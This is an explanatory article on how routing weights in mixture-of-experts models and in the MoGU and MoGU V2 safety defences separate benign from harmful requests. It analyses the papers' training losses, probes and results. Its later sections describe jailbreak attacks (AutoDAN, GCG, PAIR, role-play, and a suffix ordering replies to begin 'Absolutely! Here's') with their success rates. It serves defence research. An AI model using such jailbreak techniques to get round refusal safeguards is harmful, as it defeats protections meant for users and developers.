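# Router weights and how language models separate benign from harmful inputs

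## What a router is and what its weights record

In a large language model, a router is a small component inside a layer that assigns a weight to each of several alternative sub-networks. Each weight sets how much one sub-network contributes to the layer's output, and the router computes new weights for every piece of text that passes through the layer. Researchers can record these weights while a model runs. If the weights differ between ordinary and dangerous requests, they may show something about how the model tells the two apart. Researchers have looked for such differences in mixture-of-experts models, which have routers by design, and in ordinary models with routers added as a defence against misuse.

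Mixture-of-experts models are now the usual kind. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that all ten of the top models with a published architecture on one public ranking used this design when they wrote. (Software that sends a whole request to one of several complete models, as in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), also goes by the name of router, but it is a different thing.)

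### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its two models, whose weights anyone can download. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state, which is 2,880 numbers long in both gpt-oss models. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model, and each layer adds its output to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process to write its reply.

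Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, so that a token's hidden state comes to include material from the tokens before it. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the two as

H = X + Attention(X), then Y = H + FeedForward(H),

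where X is what enters the layer and Y is what leaves it.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "How do I kill a process" and "How do I kill a neighbour" therefore produce the same hidden states, and so the same routing weights, through the word "a", and can differ only from the last word onward.

### The expert router, step by step

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token to reduce computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two, so each token passes through 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts per layer and uses four, which comes to about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters.

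The expert router chooses which experts process each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how this works in gpt-oss-20b. The router takes the token's hidden state after attention, rescales it, and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores (four in this model) and converts their scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The chosen experts process the hidden state, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs back to it.

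The conversion uses the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a layer has four experts, its router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the model keeps two:

| Expert | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Softmax over all four | Weight after keeping two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
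| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

The last column comes from dividing 0.64 and 0.24 by their sum. Mixtral and gpt-oss pick the top experts first and apply softmax only to those, which gives the same 0.73 and 0.27. Some models don't renormalise. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a version in which the layer would use 0.64 and 0.24 unchanged. Some other models replace softmax with a function that maps each score to a fixed range independently of the others. Raw weights from different models are therefore not on a common scale.

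### What a routing weight records

A weight of 0.73 records a comparison between scores, not a degree of confidence. In the table's last column, it means only that A scored one point more than B. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave both right-hand columns unchanged. Because of the cut-off, expert C's score could rise from 0 to 0.9 without changing the layer's output, but at 1.1, C would replace B.

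The scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, so the router has no other information. Wang and colleagues prove that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, and they confirm it in five models. But tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get nearly the same scores too. The decomposition by Ye and colleagues shows why. A router with 32 experts can respond to at most 32 independent directions in a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, and the remaining directions have no effect on the choice of expert at that layer. So if harmful and benign text take different routes, their hidden states must differ, but their hidden states may also differ a great deal when the routes are the same.

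Ye and colleagues tested their decomposition with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. These probes predicted which expert the router ranked first. Using the part of the hidden state that affects routing, they identified the top expert at the same layer about 99% of the time, but at the next layer only about 35% of the time. Using the part that has no effect on the current layer's routing, they identified the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. Routing at a single layer therefore reflects only a narrow part of what the model has represented, and the part that matters changes by the next layer.

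One token passing through Mixtral yields 64 weights, two in each of 32 layers, and a 100-token prompt yields 6,400, so researchers have to summarise them. Some average the weights, while others count selections. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded how often the router picked each of the 256 layer–expert pairs and divided by the total for the layer. Counting treats an expert with a weight of 0.95 the same as one with a weight of 0.05. Either summary gives one figure for harmful inputs and one for benign inputs, and the difference between them is the benign-harmful gap. As a hypothetical example, an expert that received 15% of a layer's selections on harmful prompts and 11% on benign ones would have a gap of 4 percentage points.

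### Load balancing, and why experts rarely have one speciality

The way developers train these models works against each expert specializing in one subject, such as medicine, law or dangerous requests.

Without a corrective, training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on also receives more updates, and it soon dominates the layer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, add a practical reason for avoiding this: developers spread the experts over many processors, and uneven use slows the whole computation. The standard remedy is a penalty that training minimises alongside the model's prediction errors:

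penalty = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N).

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average softmax probability the router gives expert i. With four experts and one expert chosen per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. Sending every token to one expert with certainty gives 4.

The load-balancing penalty does not take content into account, and its effect depends heavily on the batch of text over which the developer computes it. Many training frameworks compute it over a few sequences at a time. If those sequences are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, and no expert can specialize in code. When Qiu and colleagues trained models with balancing over small batches, no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15, but when they balanced over the whole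 training batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

Wang and colleagues explain the blurring mathematically by showing, in a simplified model, that the penalty makes the router ignore whatever the hidden states in a batch have in common. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used such a penalty, and none in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load by other means. The result implies a problem for safety research, although they do not draw that conclusion. Harmfulness belongs to a request as a whole, so many of its tokens may share the features that mark it as harmful. Balancing within single sequences would tend to remove such shared features from the routing.

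Newer models loosen the constraint. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 computes the penalty over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 replaces it with a correction to each expert's score. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that training lowers this correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones, and that the model adds it to the score before choosing the top k. Both methods leave experts freer to specialise, so a small gap between benign and harmful inputs in an older model is weak evidence about a newer one.

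Jiang and colleagues looked for specialisation by topic in Mixtral and found that it used its experts in very similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Qiu and colleagues attribute such results partly to load balancing over small batches. Wang and colleagues think the more likely cause is that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one ordinary feed-forward block. Both explanations could be right, and either way Mixtral seems a poor model in which to look for an expert with a single function.

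Even when experts specialise, the speciality seldom has a simple name. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features that ideally have one meaning each. For every expert in one layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with one coherent subject would draw all 20 from a single group. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, another open model, while random assignment would give about 16.6. The experts therefore have some coherence, but not much, and one that a router favours on harmful prompts is probably also selected for much unrelated text.

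### Routers trained on labelled requests

An added router is one that researchers build into an existing, ordinary model and train on requests labelled benign or harmful. In *MoGU* (2024), Du, Zhao and colleagues made two variants of a model, one that complies with every request and one that refuses every request, and trained routers to set how much each variant contributes.

A separation between harmful and benign prompts means different things in the two kinds of router. An expert router is trained without labels for harmfulness, so if its weights separate the two, the separation is a by-product of learning to predict text with a reasonable amount of compute. It is still unclear what that separation responds to, since harmful and benign prompts also differ in topic and phrasing. Researchers train an added router to make the separation. Finding it on requests like those in the training data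 confirms that the training worked, but gives little evidence about how the original model told such requests apart. Testing whether the separation persists on inputs unlike the training data is more informative.

An added router is in effect a probe whose output feeds back into the model. In *MoGU V2*, the successor to MoGU, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a probing classifier on the hidden states of each layer and placed routers only in the layers where malicious instructions were easiest to tell from benign ones.

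Expert routers aren't trained directly on safety labels, but refusal training can still change their routing unless the developer holds the router fixed. Most chat models go through a later stage of training in which the developer teaches them to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, after filtering harmful material out of the text it used for the first stage. Comparing a model before and after refusal training would help separate the effects of the two stages on routing.

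### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and refusals

A benign input is a request that the model should answer. A harmful input, which many papers call malicious, asks for help with something dangerous, abusive or illegal, and the developer wants the model to refuse it. The label describes the request, regardless of how the model replies. Researchers usually take both kinds from published datasets, such as Alpaca for benign instructions and AdvBench for harmful ones.

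A jailbreak is a harmful request that somebody has reworded, or wrapped in other text, so that the model complies. Some jailbreaks just append an order to begin the reply with "Absolutely, here's". Others come from automated search, which may produce a fluent cover story or apparent gibberish. Jailbreaks are the hard case for the study of routers because the harmful purpose stays the same while the wording changes.

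A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Researchers detect refusals in different ways. MoGU checked whether the reply matched a list of expressions that mark a harmless response. Siddiky judged the reply's meaning and counted it as restricted if it refused or otherwise gave no real help. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts whose reply does not count as a refusal or other safe reply, so it depends on the test used.

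The choice of measure can reverse which model looks safer. In the MoGU experiments, GPT-4 also rated how harmful each reply was, from 1 (harmless) to 5. AutoDAN, a method that searches for fluent jailbreak texts, had a success rate of 84% against Falcon with a defence that alters the input, but the average harmfulness was only 1.30. Most of Falcon's replies contained none of the listed expressions and were nearly harmless. Against Vicuna with no defence, the same attack had a success rate of only 32%, but the average harmfulness was 4.74.

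## How MoGU trains a router to tell benign from harmful requests

MoGU assumes that a chat model's hidden states differ between benign and harmful requests, even when the model answers both. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier trained on last-layer vectors separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly. A jailbroken model may therefore answer a harmful request even though its hidden states distinguish that request from a benign one. The added routers are meant to use this difference to adjust the balance between two variants of the model, a glad responder that complies and an unwilling responder that refuses.

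A separate classifier in front of the model could do a similar job by blocking every request it labelled harmful. Du and colleagues object that such a yes-or-no filter blocks many benign requests by mistake. They hoped that graded weights would do better, but their training objective pushes the weights towards the extremes, close to a yes-or-no decision.

### The 600 training requests

Du and colleagues trained on 300 benign requests from Alpaca and 300 harmful ones from AdvBench. They gave each request two replies, one that complies and one that refuses:

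| Request | Complying reply | Refusing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The model's own, or GPT-4's if the model refused | GPT-4's |
| Harmful | Supplied with AdvBench | The model's own, or GPT-4's if the model complied |

The MoGU paper identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". GPT-4 wrote the refusals of benign requests by imitating an example in which an assistant declines to name the members of the UN Security Council.

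Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *MoGUv2*, kept only the first sentence of each reply as the training target. Most of these sentences begin with something like "Sure, here is" or "I'm sorry, but I cannot", so the training mainly concerns how a reply opens. (The main text of that paper names Alpaca and AdvBench as the sources of the requests. Its appendix names AdvBench and Just-Eval, a collection that also supplied test questions, though the paper rules out any overlap between training and test requests.)

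None of the 600 training requests contains a jailbreak, so the routers' weights on jailbreaks test whether the training carries over to new wording. Plain harmful requests are an easier test, because 220 of those that Du and colleagues used are the rest of AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful training requests. The benign training requests all came from Alpaca, so any difference in tone or phrasing between the two datasets would help the routers as much as harmfulness itself.

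Du and colleagues had to adapt the data for some models. DeepSeek's R1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers tried two kinds of refusal for them: one that left the reasoning empty and then declined, and one that declined within the reasoning. The second made the models safer. In another experiment, they added MoGU V2 to two models they had already fine-tuned on a reasoning task, and they took half of the benign requests from that task. Without those requests, task accuracy fell by 1.77% on one model and 5.00% on the other. They attribute the loss to opening tokens that no longer matched the task's format.

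### Two responders from one model

Both responders are small modifications of the attention block. For each token, that block computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and earlier tokens, converts the results into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. A matrix called the output projection then turns the mixture into the vector that the block adds to the hidden state.

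MoGU modifies only the output projection. Du and colleagues chose it because it is a single linear step, whereas queries, keys and values interact. They acknowledge that nobody had established which of a model's matrices matter most for safety, and that the method might work differently on another matrix.

They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original matrix untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the output projection O of each layer is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. Each responder adds one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which comes to 65,536 numbers. For an input h, the two outputs are

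glad output = hO + hA₁B₁

unwilling output = hO + hA₂B₂

where A₁ and B₁ are the glad responder's thin matrices and A₂ and B₂ the unwilling responder's. The last term in each line is a low-rank change, which means here that it depends on only eight directions in h.

Chat models usually comply with benign requests and refuse harmful ones, so Du and colleagues trained each responder only on requests where that behaviour had to change. The glad responder was trained to comply with harmful requests, and the unwilling responder to refuse benign ones. A router that works as intended relies mostly on the glad responder for benign requests and the unwilling responder for harmful ones, so each responder mostly handles the kind of request it wasn't trained on. The responders' training doesn't determine how much either one will differ from the original model on those requests.

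The loss for each responder builds on cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of a target reply. Cross-entropy is low when the model finds the reply likely. For the glad responder, Du and colleagues minimised the average, over the harmful requests, of

cross-entropy of the complying reply ÷ cross-entropy of the refusing reply.

The unwilling responder's loss swaps the two replies and averages over the benign requests. Suppose the glad responder gives each token of the complying reply a probability of 0.5 and each token of the refusal a probability of 0.1. Its loss is 0.69 ÷ 2.30 = 0.30. If the probability of the refusal's tokens falls to 0.01, the loss halves to 0.15, although the complying reply is no more likely than before. Ordinary cross-entropy on the complying reply would not have changed. The ratio thus trains each responder both to favour one kind of reply and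 to assign very low probability to the other.

### The router and its two losses

With the responders finished, Du and colleagues froze everything else and trained the routers. The router in each layer consists of two small networks of the same design, one for the glad responder's weight and one for the unwilling responder's. Both take h, the mixture of values that enters the output projection, and compute

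w = sigmoid((hUV + b₁)W + b₂).

For Llama 2, U is a matrix of 4,096 by 512, V is 512 by 4,096, and W is a column of 4,096 numbers, while b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also sets. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. It turns −2.2 into 0.1, 0 into 0.5 and 2.2 into 0.9. The layer then combines the responders:

output = w_glad × glad output + w_unwill × unwilling output.

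Unlike a mixture-of-experts layer, MoGU always runs both responders, and their two weights come from separate calculations.

Two losses shape the routers. The global loss is the cross-entropy of the complying reply on benign requests and of the refusing reply on harmful ones, averaged over all 600. It depends only on what the model writes. The local loss depends only on the weights:

- on a benign request, |1 − w_glad| + |w_unwill|
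- on a harmful request, |w_glad| + |1 − w_unwill|

The local loss is zero for benign requests when the glad weight is 1 and the unwilling weight is 0, and zero for harmful requests when the glad weight is 0 and the unwilling weight is 1. The total loss is the global loss plus twice the local loss, and MoGU V2 averages the local loss over the routers. The local loss therefore imposes this separation on every router at every token, whether or not that layer needs it to produce the right reply.

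At inference, the routers operate only while the model reads the prompt and writes the first five tokens of its reply. The original model writes the rest. This saves computation, and Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reply that opens with a refusal usually stays harmless. Most of the reply therefore has no routing weights, and if it turned harmful at the tenth token, the routers could no longer affect it. In a reasoning model, the five tokens cover only the first few words of the reasoning.

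### Each weight is the output of a linear probe

The router formula looks like a network with several layers, but it simplifies. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(hUV + b₁)W + b₂ = h(UVW) + (b₁W + b₂).

The product UVW is a single column of 4,096 numbers, which can be called u, and the last bracket is a single number, c. So

w = sigmoid(h·u + c),

where h·u means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in u and adding the results. This is logistic regression, about the simplest probe there is.

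The simplification works only if there is no nonlinear step before the sigmoid. The NeurIPS version by Du and colleagues and the MoGU V2 paper both give the same formula, although the V2 paper calls the router a multi-layer perceptron, which normally has such a step. Du and colleagues released trained parameters and inference code for Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon. The model card for the Llama 2 release, *mogu safer llama2 7B*, refers users to inference.py. The simplification holds for the method as published, but it fails for the released models if that code contains a nonlinear step.

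According to the MoGU V2 paper, the original method adds about 273 million parameters to Llama 2, 98% of them in the routers. Since each of the 64 router networks (two in each of 32 layers) reduces to one column and one constant, 262,208 numbers would produce exactly the same weights. Du and colleagues also varied the router's inner dimension between 128 and 1,024 and found that 512 gave the best defence on all three models. But even an inner dimension of 1 could produce any possible u, so larger routers can't compute anything that smaller ones can't, and the differences in defence must come from the course of training or from chance.

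Each router weight responds to only one direction in h, that of u, which limits what the router can detect. Consider four requests: how to cause a poisoning, how to prevent a poisoning, how to cause a rescue and how to prevent a rescue. The first and last are harmful. If h held only one feature for the verb and one for the noun, no choice of u and c would classify all four correctly, because each word counts towards harm in one combination and against it in the other. The router can separate these requests only if earlier computation has already combined verb and noun into a further feature. Success on such requests would therefore reflect the model's computation as well as the router's, though 300 requests from each of two datasets contain few pairs this closely matched.

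The two weights are also less independent than they look. Both networks take the same input, and the local loss gives them opposite targets. Because sigmoid(−z) equals 1 − sigmoid(z), the weights would always add up to 1 if one network's u and c were the exact negatives of the other's. A fall in the glad weight and a rise in the unwilling weight on a jailbreak are therefore nearly the same observation.

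### Why a weight of 0.9 does not mean 90% confidence

The same hidden state can occur in both benign and harmful requests. Du and colleagues illustrate MoGU with requests for tutorials on making pizza and on making a bomb. The opening words shared by the two requests have the same hidden states, so the router must give them the same weights.

Suppose that a given hidden state belongs to a benign request with probability p. The part of the local loss that concerns the glad weight w is 1 − w on a benign request and w on a harmful one. On average it comes to

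p(1 − w) + (1 − p)w = p + w(1 − 2p).

The loss is a straight line in w, so it is lowest at w = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at w = 0 when p is below 0.5. The best weight is therefore 1 whether a hidden state is benign 51% or 99% of the time.

Probes usually train on the logarithmic loss, −ln(w) on benign cases and −ln(1 − w) on harmful ones, whose average is lowest when w equals p. For a hidden state that is benign 60% of the time, the two losses compare as follows:

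| Glad weight | Average local loss | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.85 |

The logarithmic loss heavily penalizes a weight of 0.99 for overconfidence, but that weight is the best of the four under the local loss.

Trained routers can still produce weights between 0 and 1. The sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but doesn't reach either at any finite score. The effect of a small change in the score is proportional to w(1 − w), which falls from 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so training slows as the weight nears 0 or 1. The router also uses the same u for every token in every request, and the global loss may be lower with an intermediate mixture at some layers. A weight of 0.9 therefore depends on these factors as well as on any information about harm in the hidden state.

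The scale is also arbitrary because doubling u and c would turn a weight of 0.9 into 0.99 and a weight of 0.6 into 0.69 without changing any token's rank or which side of 0.5 it falls on. Within one router, a higher glad weight means that the hidden state lies further towards the benign side of u. But when comparing two layers, or MoGU with MoGU V2, a larger weight does not necessarily reflect a clearer distinction between benign and harmful inputs.

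When p is 0.5, the average loss is 0.5 whatever the weight. This case is common because chat models place fixed text before the user's request. Vicuna's prompts open with a description of a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant, and Llama 2's open with a paragraph of instructions. The tokens in these openings have the same hidden states before all 300 benign and all 300 harmful requests. If training applies the local loss to every input token, as the formula implies, only the global loss affects the weights on these tokens. Benign and harmful requests that share an opening have the same weights on it, so averaging over the whole prompt makes the benign-harmful gap look smaller than it is on the request itself.

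For any one router and token, the local loss favours the kind of all-or-nothing choice that Du and colleagues criticised in classifiers used as filters. This hard choice seems to help, since the defence weakened on all three models when they removed the local loss. If MoGU treats benign requests more gently than a filter does, the graded weights may not be the reason. MoGU also differs from a filter in using the model's own hidden states, combining many routers, and returning control to the original model after five tokens.

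### Why a weight is not a contribution

Both responders contain the original model's output projection. Write B for the original output hO, G for the glad responder's low-rank change and R for the unwilling responder's. The layer's output is then

w_glad(B + G) + w_unwill(B + R) = (w_glad + w_unwill)B + w_glad G + w_unwill R.

The sum of the two weights scales the original output, and the effect of each change depends on both its size and its weight. The formula does not force the weights to add up to 1. Du and colleagues' example weights, 0.6 and 0.4, do add up to 1, as do the targets of the local loss, so the sum should be close to 1 where training has succeeded. It can be further from 1 elsewhere, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

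Suppose each output is a pair of numbers, and a positive second number makes a refusal more likely. Let B = (10, 0), G = (0, −0.5) and R = (0, 4).

| w_glad | w_unwill | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | (10, −0.5) |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | (10, 0.4) |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | (14, 2.0) |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | (6, 1.05) |

In the second row, the glad weight is four times the unwilling weight, yet the layer pushes towards refusal because R is eight times as large as G. In the third row, the glad weight is the same, but the original output has grown by 40%. The layer adds this output to a hidden state that already includes contributions from earlier layers, so the attention block contributes more relative to them. In the last row, the weights are equal, and the attention block contributes less.

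The glad responder may well have a large weight but make only a small change. The original model already complies with most benign requests, so the glad responder may have little left to change on them, and a layer with a glad weight of 0.95 might behave much like the same layer in the unmodified model. This depends on the lengths of G and R, which the weight distributions published by Du and colleagues do not include. Researchers could learn more by recording the length and direction of w_glad G and w_unwill R at each layer, or by changing a weight and observing whether the reply changes.

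In expert routers, the weight alone also doesn't determine how much an expert adds to the hidden state. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10 adds a vector of length 3, while an expert with a weight of 0.7 and an output of length 2 adds one of length 1.4.

### MoGU V2 trains the model along with its routers

MoGU V2 responds to two weaknesses that Du and colleagues found in the original MoGU: it added too many parameters, and it left room for improvement on several models, particularly reasoning models. They attributed part of the second weakness to freezing the model, which let the routers adapt to the hidden states but not the reverse.

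| | MoGU | MoGU V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with routers | All | Later half |
| Trained together with the routers | Nothing | Low-rank changes to the query and key matrices |
| Added parameters in Llama 2 | 272.9 million | 140.6 million |
| Tokens written with routers | First 5 | First 5 |

The probing classifier did best in the later half of the layers. The saving in parameters comes from having half as many routers, since the changes to queries and keys add only about 4 million parameters across all 32 layers, including the 16 without routers.

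Queries and keys determine how much each token takes from the tokens before it. Training them changes the mixture of values that reaches the router, and the local loss falls when the new mixture makes benign and harmful requests easier to separate. A simplified example uses one set of proportions for the final token of the request for a bomb tutorial. The value vector for "bomb" scores −4 along the router's u, the other tokens score +1 on average, and c is 0. If the final token takes 10% of its mixture from "bomb", the total is 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.5, and the glad weight is 0.62. If training raises that share to 60% and the router stays the same, the total is −2, and the glad weight falls to 0.12.

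The routing weights of MoGU V2 therefore describe a model that training has altered to suit its routers. A wide gap between benign and harmful inputs might reflect a distinction that the original model already made, or one that the changes to queries and keys created or sharpened. This uncertainty doesn't make MoGU V2 a worse defence, but it matters for Du and colleagues' suggestion that the routing weights give insight into the internal decision-making of language models. The original model, which writes the reply from the sixth token onward, does not have the changed queries and keys.

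The original MoGU has a milder form of the same problem. Its first-layer router receives the unmodified model's hidden states, but that layer's output mixes the two responders and feeds into every later router's input. If the layer 5 router gives the unwilling responder a high weight, this may leave a trace in the hidden state that the layer 20 router can detect. Training can strengthen such traces, because adjusting an early router may lower the local loss at later ones. Agreement among the 32 routers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent probes would be.

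A researcher could check this directly for both versions by applying each trained u and c to the original model's hidden states on the same prompts and comparing the resulting weights with those from the modified model. If the weights still separated benign from harmful prompts, that would reflect a distinction already present in the original model. A loss of separation would be harder to interpret, because the original model might make the same distinction along a different direction. Finding that direction would require training a new probe on the original model's hidden states.

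## What MoGU's weights show on benign and jailbreak inputs

Du and colleagues measured MoGU's routing weights on 350 jailbreak prompts and 800 benign instructions from Just-Eval, using Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon. They averaged the glad and unwilling weights separately for each prompt and showed the results in box plots. In all three models, the routers gave more weight to the unwilling responder on jailbreaks and more to the glad responder on benign instructions.

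In the MoGU V2 paper, Du and colleagues repeated the measurement with both versions of the method on eleven models, including two of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. The weights shifted in the same direction every time, and they report a larger shift in V2 than in the original MoGU. Neither paper gives the medians or averages behind its plots, so the size of the shift is less well documented than its direction.

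The MoGU V2 paper concludes from these plots that routing weights offer "intuitive insight into the internal decision-making of LLMs". It also says that the larger shift in V2 and the corresponding shift on benign instructions "fully explain" why V2 is safer and more usable than the original. Both conclusions depend on how well the weights match what the models then wrote.

### The weights shift on jailbreaks absent from training

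The routers weren't trained on any jailbreaks, so the shift is evidence that their training carried over to new wording. The 350 prompts come from five attacks. The table gives the number of prompts that succeeded against Vicuna and Falcon, calculated from the attack success rates in the MoGU paper.

| Attack | Prompts | What it does to the request | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, MoGU | Falcon, no defence | Falcon, MoGU |
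|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 50 | Adds fluent text found by a genetic algorithm | 16 | 4 | 39 | 16 |
| GCG | 50 | Appends near-gibberish found by gradient search | 31 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| PAIR | 50 | Rewrites it repeatedly, for example as a fictional security test | 20 | 2 | 27 | 9 |
| SAP30 | 100 | Sets it in a role-play, for example about insurance fraud | 60 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Competing objective | 100 | Appends an order to begin with "Absolutely! Here's" | 39 | 0 | 84 | 1 |
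| Total | 350 | | 166 | 8 | 251 | 28 |

MoGU stopped most of the jailbreaks that had worked on these two models, as expected from the weights. The Llama 2 results are less informative because only 7 of the 350 prompts succeeded without a defence, and 1 succeeded with MoGU. The weights therefore shifted mostly on prompts that Llama 2 would have refused anyway.

Some of the jailbreaks also differ less from the routers' training data than they appear to. GCG and the competing-objective attack add their text after the request, so the request has the same routing weights as it would alone. Part of the shift on these 150 prompts therefore comes from the plain request. PAIR and SAP30 are a harder test because they put new text before the request, but the box plots pool all five attacks. Du and colleagues state that no test prompt overlaps with the training data, but they don't say whether this covers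 the request inside a jailbreak.

A separate classifier built on BERT, a small language model, did worse than MoGU on several of the same attacks. It returned a fixed refusal whenever it labelled a request harmful. On Vicuna, it stopped every SAP30 prompt, but AutoDAN's success rate stayed at 32% and PAIR's fell only from 40% to 36%. With MoGU, those rates were 8% and 4%. This suggests that the model's hidden states contain signs of harm that remain when an attack rewords the request, though differences in training data may account for part of the gap. The 600 training requests alone can't explain MoGU's result. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on them in the ordinary way, the average success rate over the five attacks was 35.4%, compared with 3.2% with MoGU.

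Removing the L1 term, the local loss that trains the router weights directly by pushing them towards 0 or 1, raised Vicuna's average attack success rate from 2.36% to 33.36%. These averages cover the five attacks and two sets of plain harmful requests. Vicuna's average with no defence was about 38.9%, so routers that learned only from the replies gave it little protection. Without the L1 term, Falcon's average rose from 10.49% to 23.10%, and Llama 2's rose from 0.29% to 4.49%, which is worse than the roughly 2.1% it had with no defence.

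The ablation is good evidence that the weights matter to the defence, but it doesn't show why. Du and colleagues don't give the weights of the routers trained without the L1 term, so we can't tell whether those weights stopped separating harmful from benign inputs. The L1 term also keeps the sum of the two weights close to 1. Without it, the attention block's whole output may have grown or shrunk, which could weaken the defence even if the weights still separated the inputs.

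### Similar weight patterns, different results

Falcon's weights follow the same pattern as Vicuna's, yet AutoDAN still succeeded on 32% of its prompts and PAIR on 18%. A phrase list determines which attacks count as successful, so some of these successes might be harmless replies that lack the usual apologies. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) warns that such lists can miss implicit refusals and misjudge replies that contain a refusal phrase but comply.

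GPT-4's ratings suggest that many of the Falcon replies counted as failures were in fact harmful. Falcon's replies to the 50 AutoDAN prompts had an average harmfulness of 1.88 on the scale from 1 to 5. If the 34 replies that matched the phrase list all scored 1, the other 16 averaged 3.75. The same calculation for PAIR gives about 3.8.

The box in a box plot covers only the middle half of the values, so Falcon's 28 failures, which are 8% of the jailbreaks, could all lie below it in the lower tail of the unwilling weights. That would mean the routers didn't recognise those prompts. The failures could also lie near the median, in which case the routers responded as intended but the model complied anyway, perhaps because the unwilling responder's change was too small or because the original model answered the request after the fifth token. Only failures concentrated in the tail would show that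 the weights predict the outcome. Du and colleagues could have checked by matching each prompt's weights with its reply, but they compared only the two groups.

The V2 paper covers more models and shows a weaker link between weights and results. The next table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the five attacks and the two plain sets, and the share of the 800 benign instructions whose replies contained a refusal phrase. All figures are percentages.

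| Model | Attack success, no defence | MoGU | V2 | Refusal phrases, no defence | MoGU | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 6.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 61.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.7 | 37.0 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
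| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 17.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.3 | 13.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 43.8 | 29.8 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 23.0 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

Qwen2.5 3B shows the clearest mismatch between router weights and resistance to jailbreaks. With the original MoGU, its routers shifted towards the unwilling responder on jailbreaks, as in every other model, but the average success rate of the five attacks rose from 15.4% without a defence to 18.0%. GCG's success rate rose from 0% to 16%.

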